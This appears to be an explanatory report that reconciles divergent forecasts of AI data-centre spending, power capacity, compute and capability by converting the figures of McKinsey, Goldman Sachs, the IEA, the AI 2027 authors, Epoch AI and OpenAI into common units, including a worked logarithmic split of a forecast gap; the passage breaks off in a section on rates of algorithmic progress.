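# Why forecasts of AI compute, capability and adoption diverge, and how to reconcile them

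## What is being forecast, by whom and for what use

AI forecasts estimate how much computing hardware the AI industry will build, what the systems running on it will be able to do, and how widely people and firms will use them. Banks, consultancies, chip makers, AI developers, electricity planners and safety researchers all publish such estimates, which often differ severalfold in quantity and by decades in timing. Some of the difference is real disagreement about the future, and some arises because readers compare numbers that measure different things or come from people with different decisions to make. Before comparing projections, readers therefore need to work out what each one measures, who made it and for what use.

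### From spending to revenue

The quantities being forecast form a chain. Companies spend money on data centres, the buildings that house servers, including their chips and power supply. These provide compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Developers use compute to produce models with some level of capability. People and firms adopt the models, and their payments become revenue.

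| Link | Usual measure | What a figure has to state |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Capital expenditure (capex) in dollars: money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, data centres and power supply | One year or a running total; AI only or all data centres |
| Chips and power | Number of chips; gigawatts (GW) of power that installed data centres can draw; terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity they use in a year | Whether cooling and non-AI load count |
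| Compute | Operations, the single arithmetic steps that chips perform | Per second or in total; training or running models |
| Capability | Test scores; time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes at a stated success rate | The set of tasks and the success rate |
| Adoption and revenue | Users, share of firms, dollars of sales | How often and how deeply people use the product; the period of the sales |

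McKinsey's *The cost of compute*, an April 2025 article for companies deciding how much to build, covers the first links. It projects worldwide demand for 156 GW of AI data-centre capacity in 2030, with 125 GW of it added between 2025 and 2030, and estimates that this will take $5.2 trillion of capital expenditure. About 60% goes to chips and computing hardware, 25% to power, cooling and electrical equipment, and 15% to land and construction. The total works out to roughly $42 billion per added gigawatt, but this is not the price of a new gigawatt, because the hardware figure also covers replacing AI accelerators (the specialised chips) every four years, according to MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025), a chart in which the Japanese bank relays McKinsey's projection. Assuming that the chips last six years would give a smaller dollar total for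 the same gigawatts.

Forecasts in gigawatts also differ in what they count. The chart in McKinsey's *Data center demands* (2025) shows 219 GW for all data centres in 2030, but 64 GW of that is for non-AI computing, so using the total as the AI figure overstates it by 40%. Some figures cover only the computing equipment, while others include cooling and the rest of the building. *Energy demand from AI* (2025), by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reports that servers use about 60% of a data centre's electricity on average, while cooling uses from 7% in an efficient large site to over 30% in an inefficient one. A figure for the computing equipment alone can therefore be well below one for the whole building.

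Capacity also differs from energy use. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish news article on the IEA's World Energy Outlook 2026, puts the world's data centre capacity at 120 GW now, with another 120 GW added by 2030 in the agency's main scenario. One gigawatt drawn continuously for a year is 8.76 TWh, so 240 GW would use about 2,100 TWh. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that data centres use only 1,000 TWh in 2030 in the same scenario. The figures are compatible because data centres do not draw their full capacity all year. One reason is that operators fill their buildings with servers gradually and often begin with a larger grid connection than they need, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026).

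News reports can omit a figure's scope. TRT Haber gives 17 GW as the world's data-centre capacity, a few lines before it gives the 120 GW figure. Asianet Newsable reports the 17 GW as the capacity of 93 purpose-built AI sites that the IEA tracks, which is evidently correct.

The conversions become less exact further along the chain. *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* (Hastings-Woodhouse) explains for general readers that compute is one of three inputs to a model, alongside data and algorithms. Better algorithms need less compute to reach the same capability, and the yearly reduction is usually called algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. If physical compute and efficiency both triple, effective compute rises ninefold, so two forecasters who agree about everything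 can still publish growth figures that differ by a factor of three if one reports physical compute and the other reports effective compute.

Many forecasters now measure capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours. METR's tasks come from software work, so this does not mean that the model can work unsupervised for five hours on any task.

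Adoption has the poorest data. The IEA finds no comprehensive statistics on how often or how deeply people use AI, so it relies on the large model providers, which report that active users tripled and revenue grew fivefold in a year. Power demand is also hard to estimate from usage, because energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, while newer uses such as video generation and agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text.

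Data-centre investment has outgrown what companies can pay for from their own balance sheets, so the IEA expects the pace of building to depend on how much investors think AI will earn. A projection of spending therefore depends on a projection of revenue, even if its publisher doesn't state one.

### Three groups of forecasters

An investment forecast is a projection that someone makes to raise, allocate or justify capital. Banks, consultancies, chip makers and AI developers seeking money produce them for readers who want to know how much to build and whether it will pay. McKinsey interviewed chief executives who hesitated to build at the maximum rate because they were unsure of future demand. It warns them that overbuilding strands assets and underbuilding leaves a company behind its rivals. Forecasters in this group tend to reuse one another's numbers. McKinsey's capacity chart lists Nvidia's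 reports to capital markets among its sources, and the bank MUFG repeats McKinsey's total. The bank's and the consultancy's figures are therefore a single estimate, based partly on information from a company that sells the chips.

Utilities, grid operators and the IEA forecast data centres' electricity use to plan power plants and transmission lines. A data centre can be running in two to three years, according to the IEA, but the energy system takes longer to plan and build, so planners have to commit before they know which data centres will exist. The IEA starts from industry projections of server shipments and allows for supply constraints. Because it forecasts electricity use rather than what models can do, a very capable model that used little power would barely affect its forecast.

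Safety planners use forecasts to decide which precautions must be ready, and by when. They include the AI Futures Project, a research group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*; government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation; and the safety teams inside AI companies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tie stronger safeguards to specific dangerous capabilities, for example in cyberattack or biology. Safety planners use the dollar totals mainly to estimate when a model will gain one of those capabilities.

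Forecasts are grouped here by their use, so one organisation can belong to two groups. An AI developer, for example, may show investors a revenue projection and use a capability projection to plan its safeguards. People who accept the same forecast may also make different decisions. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast but weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

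### Why "conservative" misleads

A conservative forecast can be low or high, depending on the decision it informs. A lender deciding whether to finance a data centre is being conservative if she assumes that AI will earn little, because a loan that can be repaid even from weak revenue is sound. For a safety planner deciding when a safeguard must be ready, the conservative assumption is that capability will grow fast, because a safeguard that is ready in time for fast growth will also be ready in time for slow growth.

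In writing about AI timelines, "conservative" usually means "later". Hastings-Woodhouse calls a forecast of three to five years until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most valuable work) "slightly more conservative" than one of two to three years. But a safety planner takes a greater risk by relying on the later date. Forecasts are clearer when they use "high" or "low" for quantities and "fast" or "slow" for dates, and use "conservative" only with its meaning spelled out.

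Whether a forecast is made for investment or for safety is therefore a separate question from whether it is high or low. Investment forecasters publish low figures as well as high ones. McKinsey, for example, has a constrained-demand scenario of $3.7 trillion and an accelerated one of $7.9 trillion. Fear of AI doesn't separate the fast forecasts from the slow ones either. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) put the question of whether AI will transform society before the question of whether the transformation will be good or bad. Their "transformationalists" include both people who regard advanced AI as a threat to human existence and people who expect it to be a blessing. Both groups can forecast the same early date, so sorting forecasts by whether their authors fear or welcome AI would separate some that agree on timing.

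### Forecast, scenario, target and commitment

Whether a number is a forecast, a scenario, a target or a commitment matters as much as its unit. A forecast is what someone expects to happen, preferably with a probability attached. A scenario is what would follow if stated assumptions held, even if nobody thinks it likely. A target is what someone intends to achieve. A commitment, such as a signed power contract or a firm order for chips, goes further than a target because another party can enforce it.

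Energy planners separate forecasts, exploratory scenarios and normative scenarios more strictly than most. The IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) states that "None of the scenarios in the WEO are a forecast". Its exploratory scenarios follow policies forward without aiming at any result. Among these, the Current Policies Scenario counts only laws and measures already in place, while the Stated Policies Scenario adds what governments have signalled they will do, after allowing for market, infrastructure and financial constraints. Normative scenarios start from a goal, such as net zero emissions by 2050, and map a route to it. From 2021 the agency also ran a scenario in which every national pledge is met in full and on time, but left it out of the 2025 edition.

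The 2026 edition's figures for electricity's share of the energy that consumers use worldwide show the difference. Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026) reports a share of 23% in 2025, rising by 2035 to 28% under current policies, 29% under stated policies and 35% in the net-zero scenario. The presidency of the 2026 UN climate conference has proposed a voluntary pledge of 35% by 2035, which India has not endorsed. The pledge is a target. The 35% in the net-zero scenario describes what reaching such a goal would involve and is not evidence that anyone expects to reach it.

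AI scenarios are easily mistaken for forecasts. Asianet Newsable opens by stating that data-centre electricity use "is expected to double" by 2030, and says only further down that the figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario. In a single article, McKinsey presents $5.2 trillion as the middle of three scenarios in one paragraph and calls it "our $5.2 trillion investment forecast" in another. It gives no probabilities for the three, so a reader cannot tell how likely the $7.9 trillion scenario is. In AI safety, there has been the same confusion about *AI 2027*. Sarma and colleagues describe it as a scenario exercise that traces one specific path, and a path can be worth planning for even if it is not its writers' central expectation.

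Proposed projects rank below all four. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* counts 140 proposed UK data-centre schemes that could together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. The IEA found the same pattern in Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas, and expects some of the capacity never to be built. The number of applications measures how many developers would like a grid connection. Construction is better evidence. The IEA concluded from satellite images that about a fifth of gas-power projects for US data centres had begun clearing land or building.

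### Capability, deployment and transformation

Dates for AGI also need to be sorted by the stage they refer to. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. Capability existence is when a system with a given capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment is when the capability is part of widely used products or ways of working. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a significant scale. Spending, power and compute are inputs that come before all three stages, and Sarma and colleagues warn that a given level of input does not determine a level of capability.

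Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, and economists mostly forecast its economic effects. In RAND's example, a researcher predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both can be right if AGI takes about fifteen years to have a major effect on the labour market. They contradict each other only if that gap will be shorter. (A forecast that a capability will transform society before the capability exists is hard to defend, however.) The main question is therefore how long the gap will be. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector trailed first adoption by two to four decades. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues do not assume that the old lags will hold, partly because software spreads through existing networks and partly because very capable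 systems might speed up their own deployment. User numbers are only weak evidence for a short gap, though, because they measure deployment and are a poor guide to productivity.

The RAND report discloses that large language models did the primary drafting. It says every co-author reviewed every reference, but errors remain. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" in one place as machines that outperform people at every task and in another as systems that do most professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar. It also treats a survey question on the "full automation of labor", with a median date of 2116, as requiring economic deployment. The survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, asked when machines could be built to do every occupation, whether or not anyone used them. The report's dates and citations are therefore worth checking against the originals before use,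 though the three stages do not depend on them.

Sorting forecasts by unit, purpose, status and stage removes some apparent conflicts but not others. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

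## Putting compute forecasts into common units and tracing the gap

Before converting a compute projection, an analyst should record what quantity it covers, its region and end year, whether it is a yearly figure or a running total, whether it includes non-AI computing, and whether the publisher means it as a forecast, a scenario or a target.

McKinsey's $5.2 trillion is the middle of three scenarios for 2025 to 2030. Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking Trillions* from Goldman Sachs's in-house institute, give a larger total of $7.6 trillion for 2026 to 2031, with annual AI capital expenditure rising from $765 billion to $1.6 trillion. On the safety side, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, supplied the compute figures for the scenario *AI 2027*, counting chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for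 a scenario about Europe's position in AI, attributes a projection of 435 GW by 2030 to the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations (often written 2e29) will probably be feasible by 2030. The main scenario in the IEA's World Energy Outlook 2026 has 240 GW of data centres in 2030.

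| Projection | Headline figure | Region and period | Non-AI load | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | $5.2 trillion; 156 GW | World; total for 2025–2030; capacity in 2030 | Excluded | Middle scenario of three |
| Lee and Greenbaum | $7.6 trillion | World; total for 2026–2031 | Excluded | Scenario |
| Dean | 100 million H100-equivalents; 62 GW; $1 trillion | World; chips and power at the end of 2027; spending in 2027 | Excluded | Forecast |
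| Europe 2031 | 435 GW (credited to the AI Futures Project); 370 GW (its own) | World; capacity in 2030 and in 2031 | Excluded | Estimates behind a scenario |
| Epoch AI | 2 × 10²⁹ operations | United States; one training run in 2030 | Excluded | Estimate of what is feasible |
| World Energy Outlook 2026 | 240 GW; 1,000 TWh | World; capacity and yearly electricity use in 2030 | Included | Scenario |

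Lee and Greenbaum call the $7.6 trillion a scenario framework and "not a forecast of future spending". They start from Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, assume that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on AI computing hardware, and work out what buildings and power supply the chips would need. The result is what the industry would spend if stock analysts are right about Nvidia. The revenue projections stop before 2031, so for that year they add 5% to the previous year's hardware spending. The levelling-off at $1.6 trillion is therefore a placeholder rather than a prediction that the boom ends in 2031.

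### From dollars to gigawatts

McKinsey's scenarios add 78, 125 and 205 GW for $3.7, $5.2 and $7.9 trillion, so the average cost per added gigawatt falls from $47 billion to $42 billion to $39 billion as the build-out grows. The three scenarios fit a fixed cost of about $1.1 trillion plus $33 billion for each added gigawatt. The fixed part is plausibly the cost of replacing chips in existing data centres, so the falling average needn't mean that building at scale is cheaper. To estimate the extra cost of a slightly larger build-out, $33 billion per gigawatt is a better factor than the middle scenario's $42 billion average.

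Lee and Greenbaum publish their conversion factors, so anyone can turn their dollar figures into chips and gigawatts. The other factors needed to compare these projections come from Dean, Epoch AI and the IEA's scenario.

| Conversion | Factor | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware spending to chips | $80,500 per chip, including its share of the server | Lee and Greenbaum |
| Chips to power | 3,000 W per chip | Lee and Greenbaum |
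| Power to cost of buildings | $15 million per megawatt | Lee and Greenbaum |
| Power to cost of new electricity supply | $2,500 per kilowatt | Lee and Greenbaum |
| Nvidia Rubin chips to H100-equivalents | 6 per chip | Dean |
| H100 chips to power | 1,000 W or 1,700 W per chip | Dean; Epoch AI |
| Capacity to yearly electricity use | 8.76 TWh per gigawatt, times 48% average use | World Energy Outlook 2026, by division |

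The Goldman Sachs baseline includes $5.1 trillion for computing hardware, which buys 63 million chips at $80,500 each. At 3,000 W per chip, they need 190 GW. The baseline's $2.1 trillion for buildings and $358 billion for electricity supply each pay for only 143 GW. The gap arises because Lee and Greenbaum exclude existing space from their building costs, which accounts for 15% of the required space in 2026, rising to 30% in 2031. They also say a whole data centre draws 1.2 times the power of its computers, but their dollar figures fit 190 GW without this allowance. Either the 3,000 W per chip already includes cooling, or the chips would need 228 GW once cooling is added.

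A new gigawatt costs about $44 billion on these factors, with $27 billion for chips, $15 billion for the building and $2.5 billion for the electricity supply. That is close to McKinsey's average, so unit costs don't explain the gap between Goldman Sachs's $7.6 trillion and McKinsey's $5.2 trillion. Most of it comes from the end year. Without 2031, the Goldman Sachs baseline is $6.0 trillion for 148 GW of chips, compared with McKinsey's $5.2 trillion for 125 GW. Scope may account for some of the rest, since McKinsey leaves out investment by data-centre operators and AI developers and says its total is probably an undercount.

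### From gigawatts to operations

Gigawatts are a poor measure of computing power when chips differ in efficiency. According to Europe 2031, China has 11.5% of the world's AI compute when measured in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. Energy planners need the figure in gigawatts, while anyone estimating how large a model China could train needs the one in H100-equivalents.

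Even for a single type of chip, the power figure depends on what the forecaster includes. Epoch AI starts with the H100's own 700 W and reaches 1,700 W at peak after adding networking, other processors, cooling and power distribution. Dean uses 1,000 W for the same chip in a data centre. The 8.5 million H100-equivalents that Dean counts at the end of 2024 would need about 9 GW using Dean's figure and 14 GW using Epoch AI's.

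Dean expects the world's AI compute to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. This growth would come from chips becoming 1.35 times as efficient for their size each year and factories making 1.65 times as many of them. Over 2026 and 2027 together, Dean expects the industry to add 85 million H100-equivalents and 47 GW, and to spend $1.6 trillion.

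The Goldman Sachs baseline for the same two years has 43 GW of chips and $1.8 trillion of spending. Lee and Greenbaum base their costs on Nvidia's Rubin chip, which Dean projected would do the work of six H100s. At that ratio, the baseline equals 86 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly the number in the *AI 2027* forecast. A projection made for safety planning and one made for investors therefore agree through the end of 2027, though the investors' version is higher in dollars. The match in H100-equivalents is less secure than the match in gigawatts and dollars because it relies on Dean's early estimate of Rubin's performance and treats every chip sold in 2026 as a Rubin, although many will be older models.

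### A single training run

Epoch AI's 2 × 10²⁹ operations are for one training run, and the power it would need can be estimated by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024. Meta trained Llama with 4 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 MW at 1,700 W each. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as many operations. Epoch AI expects chips to be four times as energy-efficient by then, a switch to lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, which leaves about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 GW. In later work with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 16 GW for the largest runs in 2030.

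A cost estimate gives a rough check. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report that Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that the computing clusters for the largest models of 2030 will cost about $200 billion. At Goldman Sachs's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 4.5 GW, which is within the range.

Estimating the total capacity of AI data centres from the size of one training run is much harder. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI assumed that the best-supplied company might hold a third of US AI capacity and put 80% of it into a single run, or 26% of the total. *AI in 2030* reports that frontier training runs use about 2.5% of installed capacity. A 6 GW run would imply 23 GW of AI data centres at the first share and 240 GW at the second. The shares differ partly because the first describes what one company could use in the United States and the second describes current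 practice, but no fixed percentage will work for 2030. The 2 × 10²⁹ figure also describes what developers could do, and Epoch AI leaves open whether they will want to spend the money.

Growth rates need the same care, because a headline about "the growth of AI compute" could refer to any of four quantities that grow at different rates. In *AI in 2030*, the compute in a frontier training run grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, or 1,000 to 3,000 over five years. The installed computing power of leading AI chips grows by a factor of 2.3 a year (64 over five years), the power demand of frontier AI by 2.1 (41 over five years), and AI's total energy demand by 1.6 (10 over five years).

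### World AI capacity in 2030

The 435 GW figure doesn't appear in Dean's article, which stops at 62 GW in 2027. Europe 2031 links the figure to a spreadsheet and calls it global AI compute. It therefore seems to be the total power that AI data centres would need in 2030, which makes it comparable with McKinsey's 156 GW, not with the 125 GW of additions.

To reach 435 GW in 2030, the total would have to grow 1.9 times a year after 2027. But Dean expects limits on silicon wafer production to slow growth in chip output after 2027 from 1.65 to about 1.25 times a year. If annual additions grew at that slower rate from 33 GW in 2027, and each chip needed the same power as before, the total in 2030 would be about 220 GW. The 435 GW figure must therefore depend on faster growth than the article describes.

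The AI Futures Project has apparently lowered the figure since. Europe 2031 says the group's forthcoming work projects slower growth, and an earlier draft of the same page gave the new projection as 300 GW in 2030. Europe 2031 itself estimates 370 GW in 2031, when it expects growth to have slowed to 1.25 times a year, which also implies about 300 GW in 2030. RAND similarly projects that AI data centres would need up to 327 GW by 2030 if exponential growth continues, as quoted in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

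The IEA's 240 GW includes non-AI computing, which an analyst has to remove before comparing it with these figures. McKinsey expects AI to account for about 70% of data-centre capacity in 2030. Applying that share to the IEA's total gives about 170 GW for AI. Alternatively, Europe 2031 estimates roughly 30 GW of AI capacity at the beginning of 2026. If all of the 120 GW that the IEA expects the world to add went to AI, the total would be 150 GW.

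The IEA's 1,000 TWh implies that data centres use 48% of their capacity on average. Experts whom Epoch AI consulted estimated 40 to 50%, and Dominion, a large Virginia utility, reports 60%. The IEA's projection has changed little in a year. A January 2026 chart from Columbia Business School shows the IEA's earlier base case for 2030 at 945 TWh and other published figures ranging from 612 to 1,591 TWh.

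| Projection | World AI capacity in 2030 | How the figure arises |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 109, 156 or 236 GW | 31 GW of existing capacity plus 78, 125 or 205 GW |
| Lee and Greenbaum | 130 to 178 GW | Low: chips last four years. High: 148 GW of new chips plus 30 GW of existing ones, with no retirements |
| World Energy Outlook 2026 | 150 to 170 GW | 240 GW less non-AI computing |
| AI Futures Project, according to Europe 2031 | 435 GW, later about 300 GW | Already in these units |
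| Dean | No figure; 62 GW in 2027 | Already in these units |
| Epoch AI | No figure; about 6 GW for one run | No reliable share for conversion |

After conversion, the forecasts from Goldman Sachs, the energy agency and the consultancy's middle scenario are close together, while the safety-planning figure is about twice as high. The Goldman Sachs baseline and the *AI 2027* forecast agree until the end of 2027, so the disagreement is about the following three years. To get from 62 GW to 300 GW in that time, the industry would have to add 79 GW a year, compared with 35 GW a year in the Goldman Sachs baseline.

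At the $30 billion per gigawatt that Dean's 2027 figures imply, 79 GW a year would cost $2.4 trillion, or $3.5 trillion at Goldman Sachs's $44 billion. The baseline averages $1.4 trillion. The main questions are therefore whether companies can and will spend about twice what Wall Street's estimates imply, and whether factories could supply the chips.

### Four assumptions behind the $7.6 trillion

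Lee and Greenbaum find that the total depends most on assumptions about how long chips last, what a data centre costs, which chips companies buy, and how long projects are delayed.

They call the useful life of chips the most influential of these, but their calculation shows its effect on depreciation, the yearly charge by which owners spread the cost of a purchase over its life. Over six years, depreciation totals $4.0 trillion if chips last three years and $2.2 trillion if they last seven. Purchases stay at $5.1 trillion in both cases because the model takes Nvidia's sales as given. Chip life determines how much of the purchased computing capacity is still in use. If chips last six years, all 190 GW bought from 2026 onwards would still be running at the end of 2031. If they last four, owners would have retired the chips bought in 2026 and 2027, leaving 147 GW. Replacing the retired chips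 at the same price would cost another $1.2 trillion.

The evidence on chip life is mixed. Nvidia brings out a much better design every year, which pushes owners to replace old chips early. Yet the rental prices of older Nvidia chips such as the A100 and H100 are still high enough to suggest useful lives of five or six years, or longer. Lee and Greenbaum point out that prices may be high only because computing is scarce now, in which case they would be weak evidence of how long chips last once supply catches up.

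Traditional cloud data centres cost around $10 million per megawatt, while recent estimates for AI data centres are $15 million to $20 million, because denser racks need liquid cooling and more elaborate power equipment. Varying the assumed cost between $11 million and $19 million per megawatt moves spending on buildings between $1.6 trillion and $2.7 trillion, which changes the $7.6 trillion total by less than 8% in either direction.

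Whether cheaper chips reduce total spending depends on how buyers set their budgets. Nvidia earns a gross margin of about 75% on its data-centre chips, so buyers have a reason to switch to cheaper custom designs. If switching made each operation 20% cheaper, a company that needs a fixed amount of computing would cut a $100 billion budget to $80 billion. A company that spends whatever it can raise would keep the $100 billion and buy 25% more operations. The baseline is closer to the second case, so cheaper chips change who earns the money and how much computing it buys, but hardly change total spending.

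Projects are delayed by queues for grid connections, permits, and shortages of skilled workers and equipment such as transformers. These delays change any spending total that stops at a fixed date, even though a late project costs about the same because the price of a chip or a building doesn't change with the delay. If all the spending in the Goldman Sachs baseline slipped by six months, half of the 2030 budget, about $790 billion, would move past the end of that year. The total to 2030 would fall from $6.0 trillion to $5.2 trillion, which is McKinsey's figure, without any project being cancelled. When two running totals differ by this much, an analyst should check whether the lower one only reflects the same construction happening later.

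A bottleneck can even raise spending, for example when a company builds its own power plant because it can't wait for the grid. It permanently reduces spending if investors withdraw because stalled projects make them doubt that revenue will arrive in time. Lee and Greenbaum think conditions in 2026 are closer to postponement, but that "the buffer is not wide". The IEA also expects bottlenecks to mainly affect timing. It considers the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely because of these bottlenecks, but sees a possible higher case after 2030 as investment relieves the shortages.

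### Splitting a gap into its causes

Once two forecasts are in the same units, an analyst can work out how much of the remaining gap each assumption accounts for. Growth rates multiply, so it is natural to use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

In an invented example, set A has spending on compute growing 15% a year and the compute that a dollar buys growing 30% a year. In set B, those rates are 50% and 40%. Both sets start from the same level and run for five years.

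| | Set A | Set B | B divided by A | Natural logarithm | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2.01 times | 7.59 times | 3.78 | 1.33 | 78% |
| Compute per dollar | 3.71 times | 5.38 times | 1.45 | 0.37 | 22% |
| Compute bought per year | 7.47 times | 40.84 times | 5.47 | 1.70 | 100% |

Compute bought per year is spending times compute per dollar, so the ratio of 5.47 is 3.78 times 1.45. The logarithms of these two numbers add up to the logarithm of the whole gap, and dividing each by the total gives its share:

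share due to spending = ln(1.50 / 1.15) / [ln(1.50 / 1.15) + ln(1.40 / 1.30)] = 0.266 / 0.340 = 78%

The number of years cancels out, because the growth rates are constant.

Without logarithms, the share of the gap attributed to spending depends on which assumption the analyst changes first. Giving set A the spending growth of set B raises its result from 7.5 to 28.2, which closes 62% of the gap to 40.8. If the analyst changes compute per dollar first, spending accounts for 90% of the gap. The logarithmic split attributes 78% to spending in either order. With this result, the two forecasters would know to argue mostly about budgets and much less about chip prices.

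The method also works on published figures. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites Epoch AI's estimate that frontier training compute has grown since 2018 because each year training runs used 1.7 times as many chips, lasted 1.5 times as long, and ran on chips 1.4 times as fast. On a log scale, these factors account for 42%, 32% and 26% of the growth. About a third therefore came from longer training, which needs more energy but no additional data-centre capacity. Epoch AI likewise separates its projections of training compute into inputs such as investment in the largest run and hardware price-performance.

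A factor's share of the gap can also be negative. McKinsey's accelerated scenario costs 1.52 times as much as its middle one, with 1.64 times as much added capacity and a 7% lower cost per added gigawatt. Capacity therefore accounts for 118% of the gap in spending, and unit cost accounts for −18%.

Small differences in growth rates can matter too. Dean assumes that the compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that it had grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, a figure Heffernan also cites. Over five years, this difference alone would make a forecast that uses Epoch AI's rate 37% higher than Dean's for the same spending.

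The split has limits. If the two forecasts start from different levels, the ratio of those levels has to be included as another factor. The invented example covers purchases in a single year, so its percentages won't apply to the total stock of chips, which also depends on earlier purchases and on retirements. The shares also don't show what caused the gap. If cheaper compute leads companies to spend more, as in the Goldman Sachs baseline, some of the gap that the table assigns to spending comes from chip prices.

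### OpenAI's plans to 2030

OpenAI's spending plans are still targets, not forecasts, after their units are converted. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it was aiming for about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported a 25% increase, to $750 billion. A July presentation that OpenAI prepared for a computing deal lists $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to the Financial Times, as relayed in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

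The July figure is 43% higher than the February one, but Stan warns that they may not cover the same things. The February figure was for compute, and the July one was for computing power and infrastructure. An analyst should establish whether the two figures cover the same things before treating the whole increase as a change of plan.

A company may raise a target to secure a supplier or lower it to reassure investors, even if the amount of computing it expects hasn't changed. OpenAI presented the February figure as a more moderate target. The target also depends on other targets, including revenue. In the July presentation, revenue grows from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or 77% a year. According to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), the company expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027 and still expects to use up another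 $40 billion of cash that year. If revenue falls short, OpenAI will need to raise more outside money or scale back its plan.

In November 2026 the research firm Bernstein added up OpenAI's disclosed deals and arrived at $614 billion of infrastructure spending by 2030, according to *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元，低于此前 7500 亿美元传闻* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. This total assumes that every contract runs to schedule. Bernstein notes that late data centres, cancelled projects and changed hardware orders could reduce or postpone the payments, which fall due in stages as capacity comes into use. Yearly spending would peak at $184 billion in 2031, after the period that most of the published totals cover. OpenAI has said it intends to spend $856 billion, and its known contracts would cost $614 billion, but neither figure is a forecast of what it will spend.

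The plans in gigawatts are just as unclear. Epoch AI reports an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations* reports that Nvidia's chief executive said in August 2026 that OpenAI had committed to 12 GW by 2030. It also reports Sam Altman's warning that several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders. If both figures cover all of OpenAI's capacity, they give dates up to three years apart for roughly the same amount.

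OpenAI's spending also overlaps with the world totals. Its agreements with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon come to $688 billion over five to eight years, and much of that is rent for data centres that its partners finance. The McKinsey and Goldman Sachs figures already include the capital expenditure on those buildings and chips, so adding OpenAI's $856 billion to either would count the same data centres twice.

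## Why the same compute gives different capability forecasts

Forecasters who agree on how many chips the world will have can still make capability forecasts that differ by decades. To get from chips to capabilities, they have to estimate how quickly algorithms will improve, how much capability a given amount of effective compute produces, and whether AI will speed up AI research. They also have to choose which capability to forecast.

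*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), gives a typical starting point. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which the report rounds down to 10. The report describes this part of the forecast as fairly tractable, because compute has grown steadily for a decade. It is much harder to say how effective compute translates into capability.

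### How fast algorithms improve

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3x to 60x a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. Much of this range comes from researchers measuring different things.

The figure of 3 comes from image recognition, where researchers tracked how much compute it took to match AlexNet, a model from 2012. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single capability scale and looks for later models that reached the same level with less training compute. It also measures how much capability rises for a fixed amount of compute. This second measure is in points on the scale, so it can't be compared directly with the other figures.

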